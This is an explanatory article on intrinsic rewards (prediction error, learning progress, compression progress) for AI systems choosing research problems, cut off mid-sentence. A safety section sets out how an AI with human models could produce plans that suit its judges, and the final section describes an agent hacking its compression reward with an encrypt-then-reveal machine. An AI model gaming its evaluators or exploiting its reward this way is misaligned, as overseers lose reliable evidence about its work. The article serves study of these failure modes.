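# Curiosity, compression progress and learning progress as research drives without human goals

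## What it means for an AI to choose research problems without human goals

In artificial intelligence, an intrinsic reward is a score that a learning system computes from its own learning, or from the novelty of what it finds, and then tries to increase. More commonly, people set a task, such as winning a game or finding a compound that binds to a certain protein, and score the system on how well it does. Researchers have based intrinsic rewards on how badly the system predicted what happened next, how fast its predictions are improving, how much more briefly it can describe its data, how far an experiment shifts its beliefs, or how much a new result differs from earlier ones. A system that acts on such a score chooses what to study in the sense that it seeks out some things and passes over others without a person telling it which.

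The idea developed over several decades in robotics and game-playing programs, mostly as a way to get machines to explore. Engineers now also try it in laboratories, theorem provers and research agents built on language models. These systems explore science itself, and it matters much more whether the problems they pick are worth anyone's time.

### Answering a question and choosing one

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, divide scientific research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones. They observe that developers of language-model agents have worked mostly on answering. Protein structure prediction is a clear example of answering. A biologist supplies the sequence and the program returns a structure, but biologists had decided that the problem was worth years of effort long before any program could solve it.

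An AI can have more or less choice over its research problems. A person can give it a specific question ("does this alloy crack above 400 degrees?"), only a domain ("find out what you can about this alloy"), or neither. Amayuelas and colleagues want the field to reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that meet stricter conditions than most now do. They consider an agent's work task-driven if people gave it the material to study, even if it invents its own hypotheses about that material. They call inquiry open-ended only when the agent itself decides what to model and what is worth understanding.

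This has become a practical matter because AI has sped up generating ideas more than running experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported that 41% of 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists reporting a growing backlog are a large minority, but the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

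Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey also did not examine the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though he suspects many are worth considering. A laboratory that can run ten experiments and has a hundred plausible ideas needs some way of ranking them, and Codreanu expects AI to help by scoring ideas for feasibility, novelty and expected value. It is hard to decide how much each criterion should count, because a doubtful hypothesis that is expensive to test may be far more valuable, if true, than an easily tested one that adds very little. About half of the respondents also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so a longer list of hypotheses does not necessarily mean bolder ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research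 agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

AI already plays some part in choosing research problems. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the model to propose what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually brought the idea themselves and asked for refinement or criticism. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the study, reports that scientists asked the model to propose a research question in about 23% of messages about research ideas, asked it to improve an existing idea in 36%, and supplied a specific question in 35%. In all these cases a scientist decides what to do with the reply, and the model's standard for a promising topic comes from what people have written, whereas an intrinsic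 reward would replace both the scientist's decision and that standard.

### The safety case for an AI that knows science and not people

Some safety researchers care where problems come from for a different reason, which is that they would like an advanced AI to know a great deal about science and as little as possible about people. In a 2020 proposal called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), developers train a model only on abstract problems from those fields. They then use transparency tools, which inspect what happens inside a model, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. A system with no model of people should be much worse at tricking them. Such a narrow system could still be worth building because some purely technical problems, such as protein folding, are valuable enough to justify it.

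The general argument appeared a year earlier in *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which uses "human model" for anything in an AI system that learns what people want or approve of, or that imitates how they think. Kumar and Garrabrant mainly worry that human models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose engineers want an AI to design a transit network for a new city, and they first judge a design it produces for an invented city. If the AI knows nothing about human judgement, the engineers' approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may instead have found a design that suits the judges, and a bad plan that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who revises from past exam papers, whose marks rise but become a worse guide to what the student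 knows.

They also expect bugs to do less harm in a system without human models. A programming error that reverses the sign of an objective about abstract puzzles makes the system fail at puzzles, while the same error in an objective about human welfare could do far more harm. Manipulating people also requires a good understanding of psychology, and a system that can predict how people respond needs little more to manipulate them.

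None of this makes a science-only system safe. A powerful enough one might still acquire aims that conflict with ours, or build a second model that reasons about the outside world. It could not help with research on aligning AI with human wishes, since its safety depends on never thinking about humans. If people closely supervise how the system reasons, it is likely to learn about them, so a strict ban on modeling humans would also rule out close supervision, which might be the more valuable safeguard.

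Kumar and Garrabrant leave open what such a system should work on. Human preferences are the usual source of information about useful behaviour. Without them, somebody has to turn useful aims into exact tasks that make no reference to people, such as proving theorems. The system needs no research drive while people can supply such tasks. The difficulty starts when they run low on tasks, or when nobody outside the system is in a position to think of the best next question. Training the system on citations or referees' ratings would reintroduce a human model. An intrinsic reward seems to avoid this, because the system computes it from its own data and errors. Kumar and Garrabrant do not propose such a reward, so the step from their open question to this remedy is an inference.

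Language models learn from human writing, so a research agent built on one has a detailed model of people, whatever reward its developers add. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The safety argument therefore covers only systems trained in such virtual worlds.

### Terms from learning theory and information theory

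An agent is a program that takes actions and receives observations. A simple example is a thermostat program that switches a heater and reads a thermometer. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, such as one point for each minute the room stays at 20 degrees. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, keeps track of which ones led to more reward, and takes those more often. If one lever gives a point on one pull out of ten and another gives a point on five out of ten, after a few dozen pulls the agent will mostly use the second lever.

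The method struggles where rewards are rare. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026), which calls for turning ideas such as curiosity and surprise into computable objectives, uses *Super Mario* as an example. A player has to make many moves to finish a level and can seldom tell whether a given move helped. Researchers therefore gave agents an extra, intrinsic reward for actions whose consequences the agents could not yet predict well. Agents with this reward learned to play many computer games without using the games' own scores.

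Several intrinsic rewards measure changes in belief, expressed as probabilities. Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins, and a program draws one without inspecting it. Its prior, the probability it gives each kind before seeing evidence, is one half. It tosses the coin once and gets heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the coin is now twice as likely to be two-headed as fair. The posterior, the probability after the evidence, is two thirds for two-headed and one third for fair. Tails would have shown that the coin was fair.

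A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, by the formula

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each. The program's prior about its coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. After heads the entropy is 0.92 bits, and after tails it would be zero.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a change of belief the formula is

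D = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior).

Heads gives 0.08 bits, since the belief changed only a little, and tails gives 1 bit. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the belief did not change. If prior and posterior were swapped in the formula, tails would give infinity, because the program had given probability 1/2 to a coin that the toss ruled out. Krenn and Champion call the divergence of posterior from prior Bayesian surprise. They distinguish it from Shannon's surprisal, which measures how improbable the result was, regardless of how much the belief changed. Surprisal is log₂(1/p) for a result of probability p, or 0.42 bits for heads and 2 bits for tails.

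The same coin illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Before the first toss, the program gives heads a probability of three quarters, so the result has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the type of coin were known, the average entropy would fall to 0.5 bits, because the fair coin has one bit and the two-headed coin has none. The difference of 0.31 bits is reducible uncertainty, often called "epistemic", which more data can remove. The other 0.5 bits are irreducible, or "aleatoric", and remain however many earlier tosses the program has recorded. A program with a high-speed camera filming the toss might predict the result better, so the boundary between the two kinds depends partly on the instruments.

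### Noise, trivia, invented puzzles, and the people behind the score

Once the program knows that its coin is fair, every further toss still has a surprisal of 1 bit, but its Bayesian surprise is zero. An agent rewarded for surprisal could toss that coin forever and keep receiving reward. The literature calls this attraction to noise the noisy-television problem, after the picture of an agent stuck in front of a screen of static. Amayuelas and colleagues trace it to early curiosity rewards based on prediction error. The error never falls on irreducible noise, so the agent continues to be rewarded.

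Rewarding an agent only for reducing uncertainty that can be reduced stops it from pursuing coin flips, but not easy trivia. A random ten-digit serial number on a banknote carries about 33 bits, which the agent can learn just by looking. Whether a new drug works, at even odds, carries 1 bit and may take years to find out. An agent that counts only bits will therefore read banknotes, and by its own measure this is not an error, because it does learn something from each note.

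A system that sets its own tasks and is rewarded for improvement may keep inventing puzzles whose solutions teach it nothing about anything else. For example, a program could invent a board game with arbitrary rules, master it, change a rule and master it again, earning a reward each time its skill improves. A program that memorizes trivia at least learns about the world, and it eventually exhausts any one collection of facts, whereas it can keep inventing games indefinitely. Useless puzzles are hard to identify in advance, because mathematicians also invent rules and study what follows from them, and some of their results turn out to matter well outside the system of rules they came from.

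A score that makes no mention of human goals still depends on human choices. In the coin example, somebody decided that the program's beliefs would be about which kind of coin it held. Had that person chosen the year on the coin instead, the program would have learned from reading the date rather than from tossing the coin, even with the same formula and the same drawer. People also choose the sensors, the available actions, the learning algorithm and the world in which the agent trains, and any of these can steer the research as strongly as an explicit goal. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that even highly abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them, so a system may pick up traces of human purposes from problems that never refer to humans.

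## Prediction error and learning progress as rewards

Many intrinsic rewards are based on how well a system predicts its next observation. Such a system has a predictor, a measure of the predictor's error, and a policy that chooses actions. The policy chooses an action, and the predictor forecasts the resulting sensor readings. The system then measures the error against the actual observation, turns that error into a reward, and uses the reward to train the policy by reinforcement learning. It also uses the observation to improve the predictor, so an action that earns a large reward early in training may earn almost none later.

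Designers can reward an agent for prediction error, which sends it to places where it predicts badly, or for a fall in that error, which sends it to places where its predictions are improving. The two rewards often lead to similar behaviour in a world without randomness, but they lead to different behaviour once the agent can find something that nobody could predict.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, tried rewarding both prediction error and learning progress within about a year. His 1990 design rewarded the policy in proportion to the predictor's errors. Then Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described a system of four networks that sought situations where it had learned to expect to learn something. Its reward was the rate at which the reliability of its predictions changed. In an artificial environment with random events, this system could outperform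 earlier ones that gathered their training data by methods such as random search. A remedy for the noisy-television problem has therefore existed since 1991. Later researchers mostly went back to rewarding error because it is much easier to compute. In 2017, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

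### Rewarding error in games and mazes

Pathak and colleagues wanted an agent that could explore using only the images on its screen. Predicting every pixel is hard, and much of the effort is wasted. An agent rewarded for its errors in predicting pixels would keep earning reward by watching leaves move in a breeze, as it would from a noisy television, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does.

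To avoid this, they trained a network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The network has to pick out the features of the image that reveal the agent's actions, and it has no reason to keep track of leaves. A second network then predicts those features one step ahead, and the reward is

r = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

where η is a constant that sets the size of the reward and the double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers.

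The researchers tested the agent in VizDoom, a research version of the game *Doom*, on a map of nine rooms. The agent got one point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. From the farthest starting room, a perfect player needs about 350 steps to reach the vest. In three runs each from that room, an agent without an intrinsic reward and an agent rewarded for errors on raw pixels never found it. The agent with the filtered features found it reliably in two of its three runs. In an easier version, the researchers covered 40% of the image with static. The filtered agent still got a perfect score, while the pixel-based agent did much worse than it had without the static.

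In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level without receiving any points from the game. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict. It did not get past a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. The agent never saw the far side, so nothing in its training indicated there was anything there to explore.

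A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will score well. Even without this signal, agents using features like Pathak's collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. With more computing power, the agent in *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. When two such agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

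Burda and colleagues suggest that prediction error led to good play in these games because designers tend to put new and interesting things along the way to winning. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks earns points and also produces more complicated patterns of bricks. The agent never saw the score, but people had built the game so that exploring it and winning it largely coincide. In some games the two did not coincide, and the agent scored worse than random play. No one has arranged nature so that important discoveries lie along the path of greatest surprise, so success in games is weak evidence of how well such a reward would work in a laboratory.

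The noisy-television problem had mostly been a thought experiment until Burda and colleagues tested it. They put a television in a maze with a reward at the far end, and gave agents an action that switched the television to a random channel. The agents learned far more slowly with the television, although some eventually reached the goal consistently after very long training. Filtering the image as Pathak and colleagues did helps little here, because the agent's own action changes the channel, so training a network to identify the agent's actions favors keeping the television among its features.

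In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, random outcomes, a predictor that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best predictor available. Only the shortage of examples is a good reason to explore, so they invented a prediction problem without randomness. One network with random, fixed settings turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers. The second network's error is low on images similar to those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so it works as a measure of novelty.

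The method did very well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player has to get through many rooms and rarely scores. With both the novelty reward and the game's points, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent that had only the game's points and 4,753 for an average human. An agent that earned its intrinsic reward from errors in predicting the next image averaged 400. The researchers saw that agent walking back and forth between two rooms, an unintended case of the noisy-television problem. They had set the game to repeat the player's previous action at random moments, so an agent at the boundary could never predict which room it would be in one step later.

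After collecting the points it knew how to get, the novelty-seeking agent often went on jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and so appear rarely in the agent's experience. The agent also rarely learned to save keys for two doors near the end of the level, since opening nearer doors brought an immediate reward. Another drawback for research is that the second network learns to copy arbitrary numbers that are not worth knowing, so the reward measures how unfamiliar an image is, not how much the agent has come to understand.

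### What a coin flip and a pattern pay

Suppose an agent can look at either of two screens. One shows the result of a fair coin flip. The other shows a repeating pattern of black and white squares, and the agent has to predict the next square. At first it cannot predict either screen, so its average error is 1 bit per look on both. The error on the coin screen stays at 1 bit. On the pattern screen, the error falls by 0.1 bits with each look, from 1 bit on the first look to 0.1 bits on the tenth, and then stays there.

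If the reward equals the prediction error, an agent receives 1 bit for every look at the coin. For ten looks at the pattern, it receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, a total of 5.5 bits. If the reward equals the fall in error since the previous look, the agent receives nothing for the coin and 0.1 bits for each of the nine looks at the pattern after the first.

| Total reward, in bits | Coin screen | Pattern screen |
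|---|---|---|
| Error reward, 10 looks | 10 | 5.5 |
| Error reward, 100 looks | 100 | 14.5 |
| Progress reward, 10 looks | 0 | 0.9 |
| Progress reward, 100 looks | 0 | 0.9 |

Under the error reward, the pattern gives less reward than the other screen after a single look, when its error drops to 0.9 bits. An agent that always picks the screen with the higher reward would leave the pattern just as it began to learn it. Under the progress reward, the agent has a reason to stay with the pattern until it has learned it. After that, neither screen gives any reward, and the agent has to look elsewhere.

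Real errors jump around from one attempt to the next, so programs usually compare averages over a window of w attempts:

LP = (average error over the w attempts before the latest w) − (average error over the latest w attempts).

With a window of three, the first six looks at the pattern give averages of 0.9 and 0.6 bits, so learning progress is 0.3 bits. For tasks that the system either solves or fails, the program subtracts the older success rate from the newer one.

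This formula measures past progress, but an agent deciding what to practise needs to know how much it would improve in future. Using past progress as the estimate assumes that improvement, once begun, continues for a while. *The Curious U* (2025), which compares theories of curiosity, describes learning progress as an easily computed approximation to an ideal choice of what to study, proved optimal only under specific assumptions.

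### Comparing like with like

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) wanted robots to work out their own order of learning, as infants do, because engineers cannot write a separate reward and a series of easier exercises for each of thousands of skills. They rejected prediction error as the reward because a robot that seeks the largest error might run into a wall again and again, unable to predict exactly how it will bounce.

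They also found a flaw in the simplest progress reward, which compares the robot's latest errors with its errors a moment earlier, regardless of what it was doing. Suppose a robot has an average error of 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.2 when it follows a light with its head. If it stops gripping and turns to the light, its error falls by 0.6 and it receives a large reward, though it has learned nothing. Real improvement at gripping might earn a reward of only 0.05, so the robot could keep switching back and forth between activities.

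Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, sorts situations into kinds on its own and measures progress separately for each kind. The robot records what its sensors read, what its motors did and what happened next. All records start in one region. When a region has more than a set number of records, the program splits it in two along one sensor or motor variable. Of the splits it tries, it keeps the one that makes the outcomes within each half most similar. If pushing hard topples objects and pushing gently does not, the program may split the region by the force of the push.

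Each region has its own predictor and error history, so the robot now compares its gripping errors with earlier gripping errors. To choose an action, it considers several candidates, finds the region each belongs to, and usually takes the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. It occasionally acts at random, because otherwise it would never find out that a region it had stopped choosing has become learnable.

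Oudeyer and colleagues tried this on a physical robot, placed on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to handle. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, gradually moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. Nobody had given it this order, but people had chosen the mat, the toys, and the sensor readings and movements that the program could use to divide up its experience.

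### A language model that predicts its own progress

Dividing a space into regions works for a few motor and sensor variables, but it is hard to see how to divide thousands of goals written in English. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses what a language model has learned about meaning. The agent is a small language model (248 million parameters) that learns by trial and error in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. It can pick up objects, grow plants with water, raise herbivores with the plants, and then raise carnivores with the herbivores. A goal consists of an instruction and the objects present, so "grow lion" is impossible in a scene that has no water for the plants.

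The agent had 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible. Another 16% required only picking something up, and 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved raising a carnivore. An agent that picked goals at random would try a carnivore goal about once in a thousand attempts.

A second copy of the language model reads a goal and estimates the agent's probability of success, C(goal), learning from the outcomes of recent attempts. The program also keeps older versions of this estimator and computes

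absolute progress = |C now(goal) − C earlier(goal)|.

The agent mostly chooses goals in proportion to this number and chooses the rest at random. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a drop in ability counts as much as a gain. Related goals lie close together in the model's internal representation, so success at one raises the estimate for those near it, including goals the agent has never tried.

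Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random and with tracking progress on each goal separately. They also compared it with a method that used groups of related goals sorted by people, who had put all the impossible goals in a separate group. Over 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without human grouping that reached a 90% success rate in every category. On new goals, its estimates of its own success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for tracking each goal separately and 0.09 for the method with human grouping.

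The agent with the human grouping learned faster than MAGELLAN, though, because it needed only a few failures to give up on all 20,000 impossible goals together. In a further test, the researchers replaced every goal partway through training. When the agent was not making progress on anything, it again found new things to learn sooner with the human grouping. MAGELLAN did as well only when the agent was already improving on carnivores and could continue with similar goals. Learning progress helps keep an agent on a productive topic, but it gives no direction until the agent has found one.

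### Measuring progress in a noisy world

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, brought progress rewards back to agents that learn from images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses a predictor and a separate error model. The program updates both at intervals. The error model learns how large the predictor's errors were before its latest update in each kind of situation, and the reward is

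r = expected log error before the update − actual log error now.

When the input is random noise, the error model learns to predict a large error and the predictor makes one, so the difference between the predicted and actual error is close to zero. Because the formula uses logarithms, halving a small error gives the same reward as halving a large one.

A system can keep its old predictor and compare that predictor's error with the new one's on the same observation, but Hou and colleagues prove that this comparison can be negative even when the system has gained information. Under their assumptions, which include normally distributed noise that is independent across observations, the reward based on the expected earlier error is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the gain.

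In a test with handwritten digits, an image of a 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random other digit. The progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. A rival method designed to subtract randomness needed about 400 steps and rewarded the two unequally until then. In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, the progress agent visited 1,434 positions when one wall showed static and 1,340 when its idle action brought up random pictures, more than any rival. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did very slightly better.

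Experiments in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car moves back and forth in a valley, show the drawback of this robustness. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. They then added a control that froze the car and returned random readings.

| Source of the reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
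|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error on features tied to the agent's actions (Pathak and colleagues) | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Without noise, four of the six other agents explored more than the progress agent. With noise, the progress agent explored the most, but its lead over disagreement among predictors is uncertain because each figure is an average of five runs and the progress agent's results varied widely. The agent that uses Pathak's features did far worse with noise, and this difference is much clearer. It fits the earlier result with the television in the maze, because the agent's own action produced the noise in both cases. Random network distillation also did worse with noise, perhaps because every random reading is new to its network.

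The progress agent scored highest in four of six comparisons on Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it reached meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. These tests cover exploration, not research, but they make it hard to argue, as people reasonably could in 2017, that learning progress takes too much computation.

### People in front of the same choice

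Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people use a similar signal. They analysed data from 382 online participants who guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. The monsters came in four families. In two, a single visible feature determined the food, and one of these also had an irrelevant feature as a distraction. In the third, the food depended on two features together, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 practice guesses on each family, participants made 250 guesses on whichever families they liked. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and gave the others no aim.

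The participants who expected a test spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, while those without an aim spent 23%. An even split would have been 25%. Telling people to learn everything apparently led some of them into the noisy-television problem, because they made the most mistakes on the random family and so it seemed to need the most work.

Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using the success rate over the last 15 guesses on a family and the change in success between the earlier and later of those guesses. A model with both measures fitted better than a model with either one alone for more than 70% of participants. Among people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families where their success rate was low.

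This does not show that following progress caused the better results, since nobody assigned participants to a strategy and good learners may make more progress to follow. People gave progress an average weight only slightly above zero, and individual weights varied greatly, so some people must have avoided families on which they were improving. In another experiment, reported in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer, Mars and colleagues found that people tended to stay longer in an environment when they were learning faster there. How new a place looked also affected where they went next. Learning progress seems to be one of several things that guide human curiosity.

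### Where progress rewards break down

Learning progress is measured as the difference between two uncertain averages, so chance alone can produce apparent progress. Suppose a program guesses coin flips and compares its success rate over the latest ten guesses with its rate over the ten before. Its true success rate is always 50%, but the two averages will typically differ by about 18 percentage points. A reward based on the absolute difference would count this as progress every time. A signed reward averages out to zero, but a program that picks whichever of many tasks currently shows the most progress will often pick one with a lucky streak. Windows of 1,000 guesses reduce the typical difference to about 2 points, but the program then needs 2,000 guesses to compute its first score and detects real changes much later.

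Rewarding absolute progress also rewards forgetting. If an agent's success on a task drops from 90% to 40% while it works on something else and then climbs back to 90%, the absolute reward counts both changes as positive and totals 1.0, although the agent ends up where it began. The agent could repeat this cycle indefinitely. A signed reward subtracts the drop and adds the recovery, and such a cycle provably yields no net gain when the test data are fixed.

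There are still good reasons to use the absolute value of learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, point out that signed progress turns negative when a task changes or the agent loses a skill, so the agent avoids the task just when it should return. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task. They also note that researchers have no standard formula for learning progress. Whoever builds the system has to decide whether the agent should return to tasks it is getting worse at or avoid them.

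An agent also has to try a task before scoring it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, stress that progress measures describe what a system learned after it has spent the effort, while a system that invents its own tasks has to decide beforehand where to spend it. Predicting progress is difficult because a topic stops being interesting once the system has learned it, and because finding out how much progress a single task actually produces may take a full round of training. In Little-Zoo, trying every goal ten times would have used half of all the training. The problem is far worse in a laboratory, where one attempt may take months. Many scientific questions also come up only once, so there is no series of similar attempts over which to measure a trend.

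If progress takes a long time to appear, a progress reward cannot distinguish a hard problem from an impossible one. Mathematicians may work on a conjecture for decades without any measurable rise in their success rate, and until then the reward for their work would be no higher than for watching static. Ten and colleagues expect progress monitoring to matter more in real research than in their experiment, because research is full of questions that nobody can answer yet. But a reward that steers an agent away from those questions would also make it give up on the solvable ones that take longest. Rewarding tasks that the system solves about half the time does not help either, because the system would be rewarded for guessing coin flips but not for working on a hard problem that it always fails.

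In all these systems, people also decided in advance what the agent could make progress on. Gaven and colleagues, for example, wrote the rules that generate the goals in Little-Zoo. None of these systems carries out open-ended inquiry by the standard of Amayuelas and colleagues. Learning progress ranks the available options but offers no way to judge whether any of them is important.

Even with a good list and perfect measurements, a progress reward can favour easy trivia, just as the count of bits favoured reading banknotes. The pattern screen would have yielded the same 0.9 bits whether the pattern came from the wallpaper in one corridor or from a law that governs every moving object. A deep regularity differs from trivia mainly in how much else it helps to predict, and a reward that scores each task separately does not measure that. MAGELLAN detects when practice on one goal improves the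 agent's chances on others, but it still picks each goal by the estimated change on that goal alone. To reward the law of motion more than the wallpaper pattern, a system would have to measure how much each discovery improves its account of everything it has recorded.

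## Compression progress as a reward

Between 2006 and 2010, Schmidhuber developed a reward based on this kind of measurement. Recording an event takes about as many bits as its surprisal, so a model that predicts data better can store them in fewer bits. The reward, called compression progress, is the number of bits saved when a better model describes the same data. A model that helps with many kinds of data saves more bits.

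### Saving bits on a lifetime of data

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent with two parts that learn separately. A compressor searches for shorter descriptions of everything the agent has observed and done, and a controller chooses the agent's actions by reinforcement learning. The agent never deletes its raw data, because a regularity it discovers later may explain old observations. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain can store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, enough for a film of reasonable resolution.

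Whenever the compressor improves, the controller receives the reward

r = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history),

where C is the number of bits needed to reproduce the whole history, including the length of the compressor program itself. Without that last condition, a program could contain a copy of all the data and seem to describe them in no bits at all. The old and new compressors must also work on the same history, since otherwise the agent could earn a reward by moving on to simpler data.

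Schmidhuber's main example is gravity. Newton's law fits into a short piece of code, and that code shortens the record of every falling apple and many other moving objects. Einstein's general relativity then allowed further compression by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large improvements in compression like these.

Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 falls, each as 100 positions of 10 bits, for a total of a million bits. Once it has the law, it needs 500 bits for the law, 10 bits for each starting height and 2 bits per position for measurement errors. The total falls to 210,500 bits, so the reward is 789,500. The wallpaper in one corridor might take up 10,000 bits. If the agent finds the pattern, it can cut this to 200 bits, for a reward of 9,800. An agent rewarded for learning progress could not distinguish these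 two discoveries, but under compression progress the law earns about 80 times as much reward as the wallpaper.

An agent also earns no reward for sitting in a dark room or watching static. Its record of the dark room is already very short, its record of the static is long, and it cannot shorten either one. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes an agent living among red boxes, each with a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes full of noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next red box, where it can expect to learn something without knowing what.

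No general method exists for finding the shortest program for given data, so any real compressor falls short of the ideal. Testing two compressors on the whole history also takes longer as the history grows, and the reward may come long after the action that led to it. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the systems built by 2010 looked at only parts of their history to save time. These systems show that related rewards can speed up learning in small artificial worlds, but they do not test the full theory.

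This design also depends on human choices. Schmidhuber points out that agents with different compressors and learning algorithms will find different things interesting, and will differ in what they count as good science. An agent that can only detect repetition would find no pattern in the digits of pi, which look random to any simple statistical test even though a very short program can compute them.

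### Science, art and jokes from one drive

Schmidhuber claims that this drive explains much of what people do without being rewarded for it. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting for as long as that description is still getting shorter. Interest is therefore the rate at which beauty increases, and something may remain beautiful long after it has become boring. A song that someone has just heard ten times in a row is too predictable to be interesting, while one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds like noise. The best next song is somewhere in between, depending on what the listener already knows.

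On this view, scientists and artists have much the same aim, which is to create or look for data with a regularity that nobody has noticed. Scientists then state the regularity exactly, whereas people looking at a painting may sense it without being able to describe it. A joke combines familiar ideas so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than its parts do separately. Schmidhuber also recalls learning to juggle as an adult and seeing in the mirror that he grinned each time he improved.

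These examples make the theory appealing but are weak evidence for it, because it is easy to find a hidden regularity in a joke or a painting after the fact. Schmidhuber proposed a better test, asking people how rewarding a task feels and checking whether the feeling is strongest when their predictions are improving fastest. Ten and colleagues later tested something similar in their monster experiment and found that progress had only a small average influence on what people chose.

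Even if the theory describes scientists correctly, a machine with the same drive might not do science. Newton's law may save a great many bits, but something outside science may save more.

### A machine that hides a pattern and then reveals it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this problem during questions after a 2009 talk by Schmidhuber. He retold the exchange in a 2016 lecture, which appears in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. In his account, Schmidhuber had proposed that the only goal an AI needs is to compress its environment better, because science and art both serve that goal. Yudkowsky agreed that science improves compression, but said that a machine that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key would improve it far more.

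Suppose a machine picks a random 256-bit key, uses it to encrypt a billion ones, and shows the agent the result. A well-encrypted stream looks like random noise to anyone without the key, so the agent has to store all billion bits. Then the machine displays the key. The agent can now replace the stream with a decryption program of perhaps 5,000 bits, the key, and 30 bits for the stream's length. The description shrinks to 5,286 bits, and the reward is 999,994,714 bits. This is over 1,200 times the reward for the law of gravity in the earlier example, even though the agent has learned only that the machine had encrypted some ones.

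At 100,000 bits per second, the stream lasts a little under three hours. The agent, which now has the decryption program, can then restart the machine with a new key. The formula does not reduce the reward with repetition, because each stream is new data that the agent could not compress until it saw the key.

Adding up the reward over the agent's lifetime shows why the machine does so well. If the agent starts with an empty record and a compressor of negligible length, the sum comes to

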